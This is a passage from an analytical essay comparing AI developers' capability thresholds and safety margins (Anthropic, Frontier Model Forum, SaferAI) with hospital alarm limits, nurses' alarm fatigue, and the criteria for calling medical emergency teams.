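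The last column of this table gives the value of *p* at which the ordinary formula would produce the same threshold, if one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

| Rule | Threshold | False alarms per 100 harmless periods | Misses per 100 dangers | Equivalent *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap misses at 5 percent | 0.36 | 36 | 5 | 0.4 percent |
| Cap misses at 1 percent | −0.33 | 63 | 1 | 1.4 percent |
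| Minimax | −1.13 | 87 | 0.09 | 6.6 percent |

A watcher who caps misses at 1 percent thus behaves as if she believed the danger rate were 1.4 percent, whether or not she has thought about that rate. She uses the same cap whether the danger comes every week or every thousand years, and accepts however many false alarms it requires. If her sensitivity fell to 1, the same cap would produce false alarms in 91 percent of harmless periods.

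Minimax protects her against a bad guess, but it raises her expected loss when danger is rare. If danger were present in one period in a million, she would lose an average of 0.001 per period by never raising the alarm and 0.87 by using minimax.

Both rules still require a threat model. To cap misses, she has to know what the evidence looks like when danger is present, and for a danger nobody has seen, that description is part of the threat model. Minimax also requires the costs of error.

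### From tolerable harm to a risk threshold

AI developers can't plot the score distributions of dangerous and harmless cases for the catastrophes they worry about, because they have no dangerous cases. They can instead start with a tolerable level of harm, then work out what scenario would exceed it, what AI capability that scenario requires, and what test score can stand in for that capability.

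A risk threshold is a limit on harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template: an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. They think companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to use alone.

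The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reached much the same view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, but the risk is hard to measure. The Forum calls capability thresholds a compromise between the two.

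Other industries have put numbers in place of X and Y. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this limit to one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft-years. Aviation regulators can check such a figure against long records of how parts fail, which AI developers lack.

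No calculation can determine how much harm is tolerable, and proposed thresholds vary widely. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank paper, tentatively suggests that companies choose one of their upper thresholds from a range of yearly probabilities between 0.01 percent and 0.00000001 percent, which differ by a factor of a million. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and to justify them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), so companies still choose the number themselves. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

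### From a scenario to a capability

Once analysts have decided how much harm is tolerable, they look for ways an AI system could exceed that level. They can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from something a model can do and ask how people might misuse it. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends combining the two approaches.

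Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, proposed criteria for choosing which scenarios deserve a tripwire. The threat must be plausible, and the capability must have some chance of arriving fairly soon. Strong precautions must be hard enough to require preparation, since a company can adopt easy ones now. Without those precautions, there must be a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. For comparison, he cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage. The description of the scenario must also be specific enough to guide the design of a test.

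In principle, he writes, the precautions should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. This is the same comparison as in the formula for the alarm threshold, but in dollars. In practice, he and his collaborators made rough estimates, talked to experts and revised the wording, and he expects judgment about likelihood and tolerable risk to remain a large part of the process.

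Some of that judgment concerns how others will react. A model that is very good at fraud might do little lasting damage if banks respond to the first incidents by improving their defenses, so Karnofsky's damage criterion may exclude it. Excluding it could be right, but the threshold then depends on a prediction about banks. If analysts leave out a scenario for such a reason, it has no threshold, however capable models become.

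One of his candidate tripwires is an AI that could advise a college-educated person without deep expertise in the field as well as a human expert could, and whose advice would give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Most companies have a threshold of this kind. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Forum finds that the core question in its members' policies is whether a model *significantly* helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use biological weapons, compared with other available resources.

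"Significantly" has no agreed value. The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much help is too much, and that this makes their thresholds hard to compare. Two companies could get the same test result for the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rule.

Developers may also disagree about what to compare the model with. According to the Forum's list from May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. A fixed year keeps the standard constant, but it may become less realistic as the world changes. A moving comparison allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to add 10 percent to the existing risk, ten models in a row can multiply the risk by 2.6 without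 any of them crossing the threshold.

### A worked estimate for one scenario

When Karnofsky wrote in December 2024, none of the threat modeling behind his tripwires had been published in an in-depth report. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) analyzes one narrow scenario, in which an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti asks what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with satisfactory attack plans.

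His model multiplies estimates of the number of people at three levels of training, the share of each group who could make the virus, how many could avoid being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20 percent, and by the number of deaths if it does.

On Righetti's central estimates, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the increase at roughly $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Explicit steps now connect the capability threshold to the tolerable harm, and a critic can challenge any of them.

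Some steps are less certain than others. A randomized trial could measure how many more graduates succeed at a harmless laboratory task with help from an AI model. But Righetti also assumes that graduates become twice as likely to attempt an attack, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year. No laboratory trial can measure that, and there have been few attacks to learn from.

His 90 percent ranges for the yearly probability are correspondingly wide, running from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI help and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. If the first range described *p* for a watcher with d′ = 2, her best threshold could lie anywhere within a span of 2.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the distance between the humps. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their central estimate was an increase from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.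 This is reassuringly close to his, but people who fill in the same model after reading the same report may share its mistakes.

Estimates this rough can still help in deciding whether to set a threshold for a capability. They are much weaker grounds for setting it at, say, a 10 percent rather than a 15 percent increase in the number of capable graduates.

### From a capability to a test score

A developer can't test the dangerous capability itself, because the obvious experiment would have volunteers build a weapon. As a substitute, Karnofsky suggests starting with what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For example, an amateur might use an AI model's help to attempt a safe laboratory task that is as difficult as making the weapon. If the amateur succeeds, the developer should assume that the model may well have the dangerous capability,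 because no harder test is available to show that it doesn't.

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier tests. A model that can't answer basic questions about biology probably can't guide a novice through a long project, so failing the easy test is enough to clear it. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model can guide a novice, because that is far harder than answering questions. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and developers can no longer use those tests to rule out danger, though a pass doesn't clearly show danger either. Developers must then interpret mixed results, and the Forum advises them not to base their decision on any single test.

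Murray and colleagues, at the research organization SaferAI, object that companies' policies set limits only on capabilities, which are one source of risk. A capability score says nothing about how many people want to misuse a model or what they would attack. Their own method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
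3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI help.
4. Find tests that bear on them.
5. Ask experts how much each number would change if attackers had a model with a given test score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values from the experts' ranges many times over, to get a spread of possible damage.

The result could be a statement such as "above this score, we are 90 percent confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". A developer could compare that estimate with a risk threshold, and later with what happened. If the model predicted ten times the usual damage and none appeared, somebody would have to explain why.

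The fifth step, which connects the score to the harm, rests on expert opinion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to succeed at one step of an attack. The experts were estimating the effect of a tool that attackers might not yet have.

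Choosing the test takes judgment too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) matches each part of an attack to the most relevant test, such as a programming test for the step of writing malicious software. One candidate is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. To simplify the link to risk, the paper ranks tasks by difficulty and treats the hardest one a model can solve as a measure of its overall ability. This works if models that solve a hard task can usually solve the easier ones. Once a model solves the hardest task in the set, the measure can't distinguish it from a better model.

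### Safety margins

A safety margin places the alarm below the dangerous level because even a well-chosen score is noisy and a model may improve between tests. The margin shouldn't also reflect how bad a miss would be, because the cost ratio already accounts for that, and counting it twice produces unjustified false alarms.

Suppose a developer decides that a score of 70 on some test marks the dangerous capability, and that random error in the test has a standard deviation of 5 points. A model exactly at the dangerous level would score below an alarm set at 70 half the time, but below one set at 62 only about 5 percent of the time. Now suppose that scores rise by 10 points for every fourfold increase in the total computation used to train a model, and that the developer tests only after each fourfold increase. Because a model could gain up to 10 points between tests, the alarm has to drop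 another 10 points, to 52. The drawback of this margin is that a harmless model that scores 60 will set off the alarm.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests that would give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in compute short of the dangerous level. At the time, Anthropic tested new models when they reached four times the compute of the last one tested, and retested its most capable model every three months to catch improvements from later training. A model that barely passed one test could therefore grow almost fourfold in compute before the next, which would reduce the sixfold margin to about 1.5.

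To use such a buffer, a company has to convert it into a test score. In the invented example, a sixfold buffer equals about 13 points, but only because the example stipulates how quickly scores rise. Anthropic did not have that information. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records that in October 2024 it admitted its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

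Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly as models grew. That argument is fair as long as improvement stays smooth, but a margin is most useful when a capability appears suddenly. The same review found that some tests had not used basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability. But such omissions always push scores down, and a margin sized for random error won't necessarily cover the difference.

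A later version of the margin had no number. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold and for any model that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the weaker safeguards, so an inconclusive test is a reason for caution. The policy does not specify how far below is sufficient, so the people reading the test results have to decide after they have seen the scores.

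## Fixed and adjusted alarm limits in hospitals

Patients on hospital monitors cross alarm limits many times a day, so hospitals have a long record of what people do after a threshold is set. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017) counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five units in San Francisco. With alarms this frequent, researchers can study both the limits and the people who respond to the alarms.

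### From a reading to a visit

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) describes monitors in Helsinki operating rooms that compared the alarm limits with a summary of recent readings, not with each reading. For oxygen, the monitor averaged the last 12 seconds. If the average crossed 90 percent, the monitor waited another 5 seconds before sounding. Heart-rate alarms used the median of the last 12 seconds and had no further delay. Once an alarm started, it sounded until the reading recovered or someone pressed a button. One button silenced the alarm but left it on the screen, and another dismissed it altogether.

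Monitors start from default limits, which differ between hospitals. The high heart rate alarm sounded at 120 beats per minute in the unit that Ruppel and colleagues studied, at 130 in San Francisco and at 150 in Helsinki. The patients also differ, which may explain part of the spread. Fidler and colleagues describe their hospital's limits of 50 and 130 as the bounds of an acceptable heart rate. This description concerns physiology and leaves out how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm.

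Hospitals also differ in how hard it is to change a limit. In Helsinki, the anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist in the room could change it. In San Francisco, staff could change the heart-rate limits but couldn't mute the alarm, and each monitor went back to the default when a new patient arrived. At a children's hospital in Philadelphia, a nurse needed a doctor's order, according to Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. The strictest barrier was in a Texas unit, where only the manufacturer's representatives could change two limits for extremely fast heart rates, according to Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*. In a German unit, Mosch, Sümer and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, found no established standard.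 Doctors chose the limits, nurses entered them, and both dealt with alarms case by case.

Staff tend to keep default alarm limits even where they are easy to change. Only 35 of the 1,873 alarms about patients' vital signs in Helsinki came from a limit that someone had changed. That figure probably understates how often staff changed limits, because it doesn't count changes that prevented alarms.

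### When most alarms need no response

An alarm is non-actionable if it is false, or if it is true but needs no response. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) gives estimates that about 72 to 99 percent of alarms are non-actionable. Bonafide and colleagues filmed the care of 40 children for 210 hours and had a physician check the classification of the alarms. In intensive care, 13 percent of the alarms about the children's condition were actionable, compared with 1 percent on the general ward.

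They then measured how long a nurse outside the room took to come and look. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes if the child's monitor had given fewer than 30 non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if it had given 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. Most of the ward's slowdown came from a minority of very late responses. The median was about the same in the groups with the fewest and the most non-actionable alarms, at 9.8 and 8.3 minutes, but the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms rose from 18 to 58 minutes.

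This looks like the cry-wolf effect from the laboratory, but the study was too small to adjust for how sick the children were or how busy the nurses were. A larger study at the same hospital did not find the short-term effect. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how quickly nurses responded, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Experience did make a difference, with nurses in their first year taking 4.4 minutes to respond and the others taking 8.8.

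Experienced nurses may have responded more slowly because years of false alarms had raised their thresholds, or because they had learned which alarms can wait. Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms, and the average response to actionable alarms was under a minute, according to a summary by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Much of the delay was therefore on alarms that did not need an answer. The study's 38 nurses had only 50 actionable alarms among them, too few to show whether the experienced nurses also missed more actionable alarms.

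The nurses could hardly have answered every alarm. In the larger study, alarms sounded about 21 times per hour per child. If each one required a separate one-minute visit, a nurse with three monitored children would need about 64 minutes of every hour. The actual workload is lighter because many alarms sound while someone is already in the room and others come in bursts, but the nurse still has to choose which alarms to answer. She does so by applying her own threshold, which the hospital never wrote down.

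The limit on a monitor can stay fixed while a nurse's threshold for going to the bedside rises. One nurse whom Zhu and colleagues interviewed compared this to building up a tolerance, "where your threshold for alarms increases". Another said that when a patient had been there for several days and the same alarm kept sounding, they would silence it without checking. Requiring a doctor's order to change the limit doesn't prevent this, and may make it more likely, because a nurse who can't adjust a badly set limit can still ignore the alarm.

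Training seems to help only a little. In an Iranian study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, ignored, delayed or switched off 61 percent of alarms without dealing with the cause before training, and 53 percent after it.

Removing useless alarms has a larger effect, at least in a simulator. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to a session with 18 alarms or one with 11. The 11-alarm session left out seven alarms that needed no response and kept all eight that did. Participants answered 69 percent of the alarms in the 18-alarm session and 87 percent in the 11-alarm session, and their error rate fell from 9.5 to 2.6 percent. These percentages cover all alarms, so they don't show how many of the eight necessary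 alarms participants missed. The experimenters also knew in advance which alarms were useless, while staff on a ward have to guess.

### Moving the limit

The strongest evidence on changing a limit comes from a randomized trial in a recovery room, where patients wake from anesthesia. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, set the oxygen alarm at 90 percent for 320 patients and at 85 percent for 327. There were 1,007 alarms with the higher limit and 395 with the lower one. But 20 percent of patients with the lower limit had an episode of more than a minute at or below 90 percent oxygen, compared with 11 percent of those with the higher limit. Episodes at or below 85 percent affected 6 percent of patients with the lower limit and 2 percent of those with the higher one. Presumably the earlier alarm had brought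 someone who gave oxygen or woke the patient.

These results measure the tradeoff between false alarms and misses. For every 100 patients, the lower limit removed about 190 alarms and added about nine patients with a lasting dip to 90 percent or below. A ward that lowers its limit to 85 therefore accepts one more such patient for roughly every 20 alarms it avoids. That ratio is the right quantity to debate, though staff could reasonably disagree about whether it is acceptable, since most patients recover from a minute of low oxygen and the trial did not measure lasting harm.

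Delaying the alarm might be a better trade-off than lowering the limit. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that a 15-second delay at the 90 percent limit would have removed 60 percent of the alarms, about as many as the lower limit did. Jämsä and colleagues calculated that in Helsinki an extra 10 seconds of delay would have removed up to 42 percent of the low-oxygen alarms, while a limit of 88 percent would have removed up to 30 percent. Both teams worked from recordings, and no patient in either study had a delayed alarm, so the calculations estimate the reduction in alarms but not whether the delay would harm patients.

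Staff in San Francisco were slow to fit alarm limits to individual patients and changed them only slightly, although this approach seems better than moving the limits for everyone. Fidler and colleagues followed 337 patients who had at least one heart-rate alarm during one month. Half kept the default limits throughout. For the rest, the first change came after a median of 17.9 hours and eight alarms. The median change was 5 beats per minute for the upper limit and 1 for the lower, and alarms did not become less frequent afterward. In one case, somebody lowered a limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms in five minutes, and the monitor sounded 41 more times in under three hours.

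Staff seem to have changed limits in response to frequent alarms. Patients whose limits changed had a median of 15 heart-rate alarms a day, compared with 3 for the others. Fidler and colleagues also found that limits changed sooner when alarms were more frequent, though part of that correlation may be arithmetic, since a long wait before the change lowers the number of alarms per hour. The pattern resembles Kac's rule, in which each false alarm raises the threshold a step.

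A limit chosen to suit the patient's condition would differ from one chosen to reduce noise. Fidler and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with an irregular heartbeat of 130 to 140 beats per minute. Raising the upper limit to 150 would stop the constant alarms, and raising the lower limit to 100 would alert staff when the treatment had worked. Staff might raise the upper limit to reduce noise, but noise would never lead them to raise the lower one, because at the default of 50 the monitor stays silent when the heart slows to normal.

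Changing the defaults for a whole unit avoids waiting for someone to notice that a setting needs adjusting. Sowan and colleagues changed 17 settings in a 20-bed heart and transplant unit and retrained its nurses. Over the next ten weeks, alarms fell from 88 to 59 per patient per day. About nine-tenths of that drop came from types of alarm that the unit had switched off entirely, mostly those for extra heartbeats. Low-oxygen alarms stayed at about ten per patient per day. Among the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after, attitudes hardly changed, and nearly all still said that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced their trust. Ten weeks may be too short for trust to recover. Nurses may also judge alarms by the share that are useless, which can stay the same when the total falls. The project did not measure patient outcomes.

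The software that prompts nurses to adjust limits, described earlier, had modest effects. Ruppel and colleagues compared two months before its installation with two months after in a 56-bed unit. Heart-rate alarms fell by 9 percent, breathing-rate alarms by 12 percent and arterial-pressure alarms by 16 percent, while oxygen alarms did not fall. The researchers also reviewed deaths and resuscitations in both periods and found none linked to alarms, but with about 670 patients in each period, they could easily have missed a rare harm. The study had no comparison unit, and the software's manufacturer employed part of the research team.

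There is plenty of evidence on how hospitals can reduce alarms, but little on how many emergencies they would then miss. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that researchers rarely assessed patient outcomes directly. One exception, on a children's unit, adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15 percent and reported up to 43 percent fewer non-actionable alarms without compromising safety. In another of the nine, fitting limits to patients increased the number of alarms. Whether reductions last is also uncertain, according to *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026).

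### Rules for calling the emergency team

Many hospitals have a medical emergency team that comes when a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates. The rule for calling the team is the closest clinical equivalent of a precommitted threshold, because it fixes the response as well as the number. *Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team* describes a teaching hospital where the criteria included a heart rate below 40 or above 130, systolic blood pressure below 90, and oxygen saturation below 90 percent despite extra oxygen. Staff could also call the team because they were worried, so their judgment could add alarms but not remove any.

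In practice, staff often don't call for help when a chart tells them to. Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, examined the records of 206 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The hospital's chart had colored zones that told staff to call a senior nurse, the patient's own medical team or the emergency team, depending on how abnormal a reading was. It also had a space for staff to note that a given reading need not lead to a call. The patients had 3,440 readings in the colored zones.

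| Whom the chart said to call | Readings | Exempted in writing | Share of the remaining readings with no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior nurse | 2,330 | 27% | 78% |
| Patient's own team | 825 | 38% | 65% |
| Emergency team | 285 | 42% | 40% |
| All | 3,440 | 31% | 72% |

Staff took the most severe zone more seriously, but they also exempted it most often. Only 35 percent of the readings that should have led to an emergency team call did. For oxygen readings below 90 percent, only 18 percent did.

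Not all of these missing calls were failures. The patients with any such reading had about 21 each, and a nurse whose colleagues already know that a patient's blood pressure is low may see no point in calling again an hour later. Studies that count differently find much lower numbers. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found a failure to call in 22 percent of 285 cases at a Portuguese hospital, but it included only cases in which somebody eventually called the team, which leaves out patients for whom nobody ever did.

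Outcomes are hard to interpret for a related reason. In Adelaide, 28 percent of the patients who died had at least one emergency-level reading for which staff neither made an exemption nor called the emergency team, compared with 12 percent of the survivors. But 28 of the 29 patients who died had do-not-resuscitate orders, and staff may have decided that an emergency team would not help some of them. Flabouris and colleagues therefore decline to draw a direct link between altered criteria and deaths.

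Altering the criteria for a particular patient is the official way to loosen the rule. A comparison of five health services in Victoria, Australia, found that all of them allowed only medical staff to do this. Monash Health Library's *Modifications to MET Call Criteria* (2024) summarizes six studies of patients with altered criteria.

| Setting | Patients with altered criteria | How they fared compared with others |
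|---|---|---|
| Melbourne emergency department, 2019 | 725 of 14,159 | Higher risk of emergency calls, unplanned intensive care and death within 72 hours, after adjustment |
| Regional hospital in Toowoomba, 12 months | 271 of 4,009 | No difference in the rate of emergency calls |
| Two Melbourne hospitals, one day | 26 of 430 | No worse outcomes |
| Large referral hospital, 17 months | 768 of 45,912 | Cardiac arrest in 0.9 percent, against 0.2 percent of all patients; more deaths |
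| Launceston General Hospital, 18 months | Among patients who had an emergency call | More deaths; no fewer repeat calls |
| Patients seen by one hospital's team, 6 months | 393 of 620 | More repeat calls and more deaths |

Doctors alter criteria for patients who are older and sicker, so worse outcomes don't prove that the changes did harm. The Melbourne emergency department study adjusted for some of these differences and still found higher risk, but vital signs and diagnoses rarely capture everything a doctor sees. *Modifications to medical emergency team activation criteria and implications for patient safety* (Sprogis et al., 2021) found no deaths, cardiac arrests or transfers to intensive care among the 26 patients with altered criteria. This is weak evidence of safety because, by the rule of three, it is compatible with a death rate of up to about 11 percent.

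The Toowoomba study gives a more direct reason for concern. Among patients with altered criteria, 93 percent of those who crossed even the loosened limit had an adverse event, compared with 4 percent of those who did not. The team is supposed to arrive before the harm, and when a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary visit, a well-placed threshold should produce many false alarms. A rate of 93 percent therefore suggests that the loosened limits required too much evidence before triggering a call. The limits were usually changed to reduce the number of calls, but the changes did not achieve this.

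Relying on the rule alone would also be a mistake. In a Belgian study of 313 patients, also in the Monash summary, a scale based on nurses' intuition identified nine of the ten patients who later had a serious adverse event. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a standard formula that combines several vital signs, identified three. The nurses' scale gave false alarms for 7 percent of the remaining patients, compared with 3 percent for NEWS. Most hospitals would accept that increase to catch six more emergencies. Ten events are few, but the result supports keeping "staff member is worried" on the list.

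Some hospitals have tried to automate the decision to call the emergency team. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at a hospital in Seoul that alerts the team automatically when a patient's score is high enough, so the alert doesn't depend on the ward nurse's own threshold for calling. The team's members still have their own thresholds for urgency, and they could start to respond more slowly if the system calls them to enough stable patients.

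### Correcting the rule for everyone

NEWS also shows how a fixed rule can be wrong for a well-known group of patients. The Royal College of Physicians in London introduced it in 2012. Each vital sign scores zero to three points, receiving extra oxygen adds two, and a total of five calls for an urgent review. On the original scale, an oxygen saturation of 91 percent or lower scores three points.

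For most patients that is sensible. But some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can make this dangerously worse, so doctors aim to keep their oxygen saturation between 88 and 92 percent. A patient of this kind who is well and has a saturation of 90 percent on extra oxygen would score five points, triggering a false alarm and an urgent review at every check. If someone then turned up the oxygen until her saturation reached 97 percent, her score would fall by three points even though she was in more danger, and the rule might not trigger an alarm while the treatment was harming her.

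In 2017 the College issued a revised score, NEWS2, with a second oxygen scale for these patients, rather than leaving ward staff to alter the criteria patient by patient, with the variation seen in Australia. On the second scale, an oxygen saturation of 88 to 92 percent scores no points, while 97 percent or more on extra oxygen scores three. A qualified clinician has to decide that this scale applies and record the decision in the patient's notes. The exception is therefore part of the rule, with a stated condition, so nurses don't have to invent it at the bedside.

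Early warning scores may also need to be corrected for age. *One Score Fits All?*, a review of such scores for older people, cites a 2022 Danish study that found NEWS underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80. Researchers have since recalibrated the score to include age and sex, using data from 95,553 emergency patients in the Netherlands, 2,314 of whom died in the hospital. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* reports that the new score predicted deaths better than NEWS when tested on 14,809 patients in Denmark. But a score that predicts death better isn't necessarily a better alarm, because age raises a patient's score permanently and isn't something a team can treat.

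Central control can also leave a rule unchanged for too long. *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards* reports that the calling criteria in the Australian state of New South Wales had not changed substantially in more than ten years. In 2018, researchers tested these criteria and several scores on records from five American hospitals. Converted to d′, the measure of sensitivity used earlier, their results are about 0.6 for the New South Wales criteria, 0.8 for NEWS and 1.2 for a score that a computer calculates from the patient's electronic record. With a d′ of 0.6, no threshold would work very well. Leaving the criteria unchanged protects them against drift, but in this case it may also have kept hospitals from using better evidence.

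Even good scores have an uncertain effect on survival. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, describes the evidence on deaths as mixed and finds no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions in randomized studies. Part of the explanation could be the gap between a score and the response to it, which was very wide in Adelaide.

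### Where rare catastrophes differ

Hospitals can usually test a threshold against what happens to patients. The recalibration of NEWS for age and sex used data on 2,314 deaths, and the recovery-room trial needed only 647 patients because lasting low oxygen affected more than one in ten of them. If the danger had affected one patient in a thousand, detecting a doubling of the risk would have taken about 47,000 patients by the usual statistical standards. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no outcomes for recalibration, so a threshold that is wrong for some foreseeable kind of case may stay wrong unless someone finds the flaw by reasoning. In principle, doctors could have found the flaw in the oxygen scale this way, without counting deaths, because they already knew why those patients needed a lower target.

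Hospital alarm fatigue also depends on frequent alarms. A company that tests a few AI models a year won't become numb to them the way staff can when they hear an alarm 20 times an hour. If the company's response weakens, the likely reason is that acting is expensive. A nurse who doubts an alarm can check by looking through a window, and a wasted visit takes a minute. When the response is to delay a product for months, and no quick check can show whether the danger is real, people have far stronger reasons to decide that this particular alarm doesn't count. Sending the emergency team automatically is practical because an unnecessary visit does little damage. Few organizations would agree to automate such an expensive response, so somebody will usually decide whether to act on the alarm, using a threshold of their own.

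## Deciding whether an AI capability threshold has been crossed

A bedside monitor compares a patient's reading with a preset limit, but an AI capability threshold is usually a written description of what a model could help people do, which no instrument measures directly. People have to gather evidence, argue about what it means, and then declare whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### From a sentence to a finding

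Once evaluators have chosen their tests, they try to get the model's best performance on them, which researchers call elicitation. A low score may only show that the testers didn't try very hard. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of five will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89 percent of the time. Whether it "can" do the task therefore depends on how many attempts the testers allow and whether a real attacker could recognize the attempt that worked.

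Anthropic once fixed part of this effort in advance, with a testing method that called for using 1 percent of compute on elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced such specifics in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from people who would misuse the model. The new requirement fits the threat better, since an attacker has no reason to stop at 1 percent. But it is harder to audit, because it depends on a debatable estimate of how hard attackers would try, whereas an auditor could have checked the old figure against compute records.

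In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The current policy, in force since July 8, 2026, still doesn't name the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks it can't yet give that much detail.

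These are good reasons, since a company that had committed to a test would be stuck with it even if every new model passed. But when the threshold is fixed and the tests are not, discretion moves from where to set the threshold to how to measure the model. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold, and evaluators run three equally good tests with independent errors. There is an 88 percent chance that at least one result will fall below the threshold, and the same chance that at least one will fall above it. Evaluators who decide afterward which test to trust can therefore usually find support for either answer, and they may do so honestly, because every test has real flaws.

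The policy also specifies who decides. Specialists inside Anthropic write a risk assessment, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what the company will do. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy's wording.

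The wording of a capability threshold, like the limit on a bedside monitor, may stay the same for years. Over that time, the two officials who apply it may come to require more or less evidence before they declare that a model has crossed it.

### Biological weapons: safeguards without a finding

As currently worded, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

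Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial of what people could do with a model's help. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described the results as ambiguous and said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

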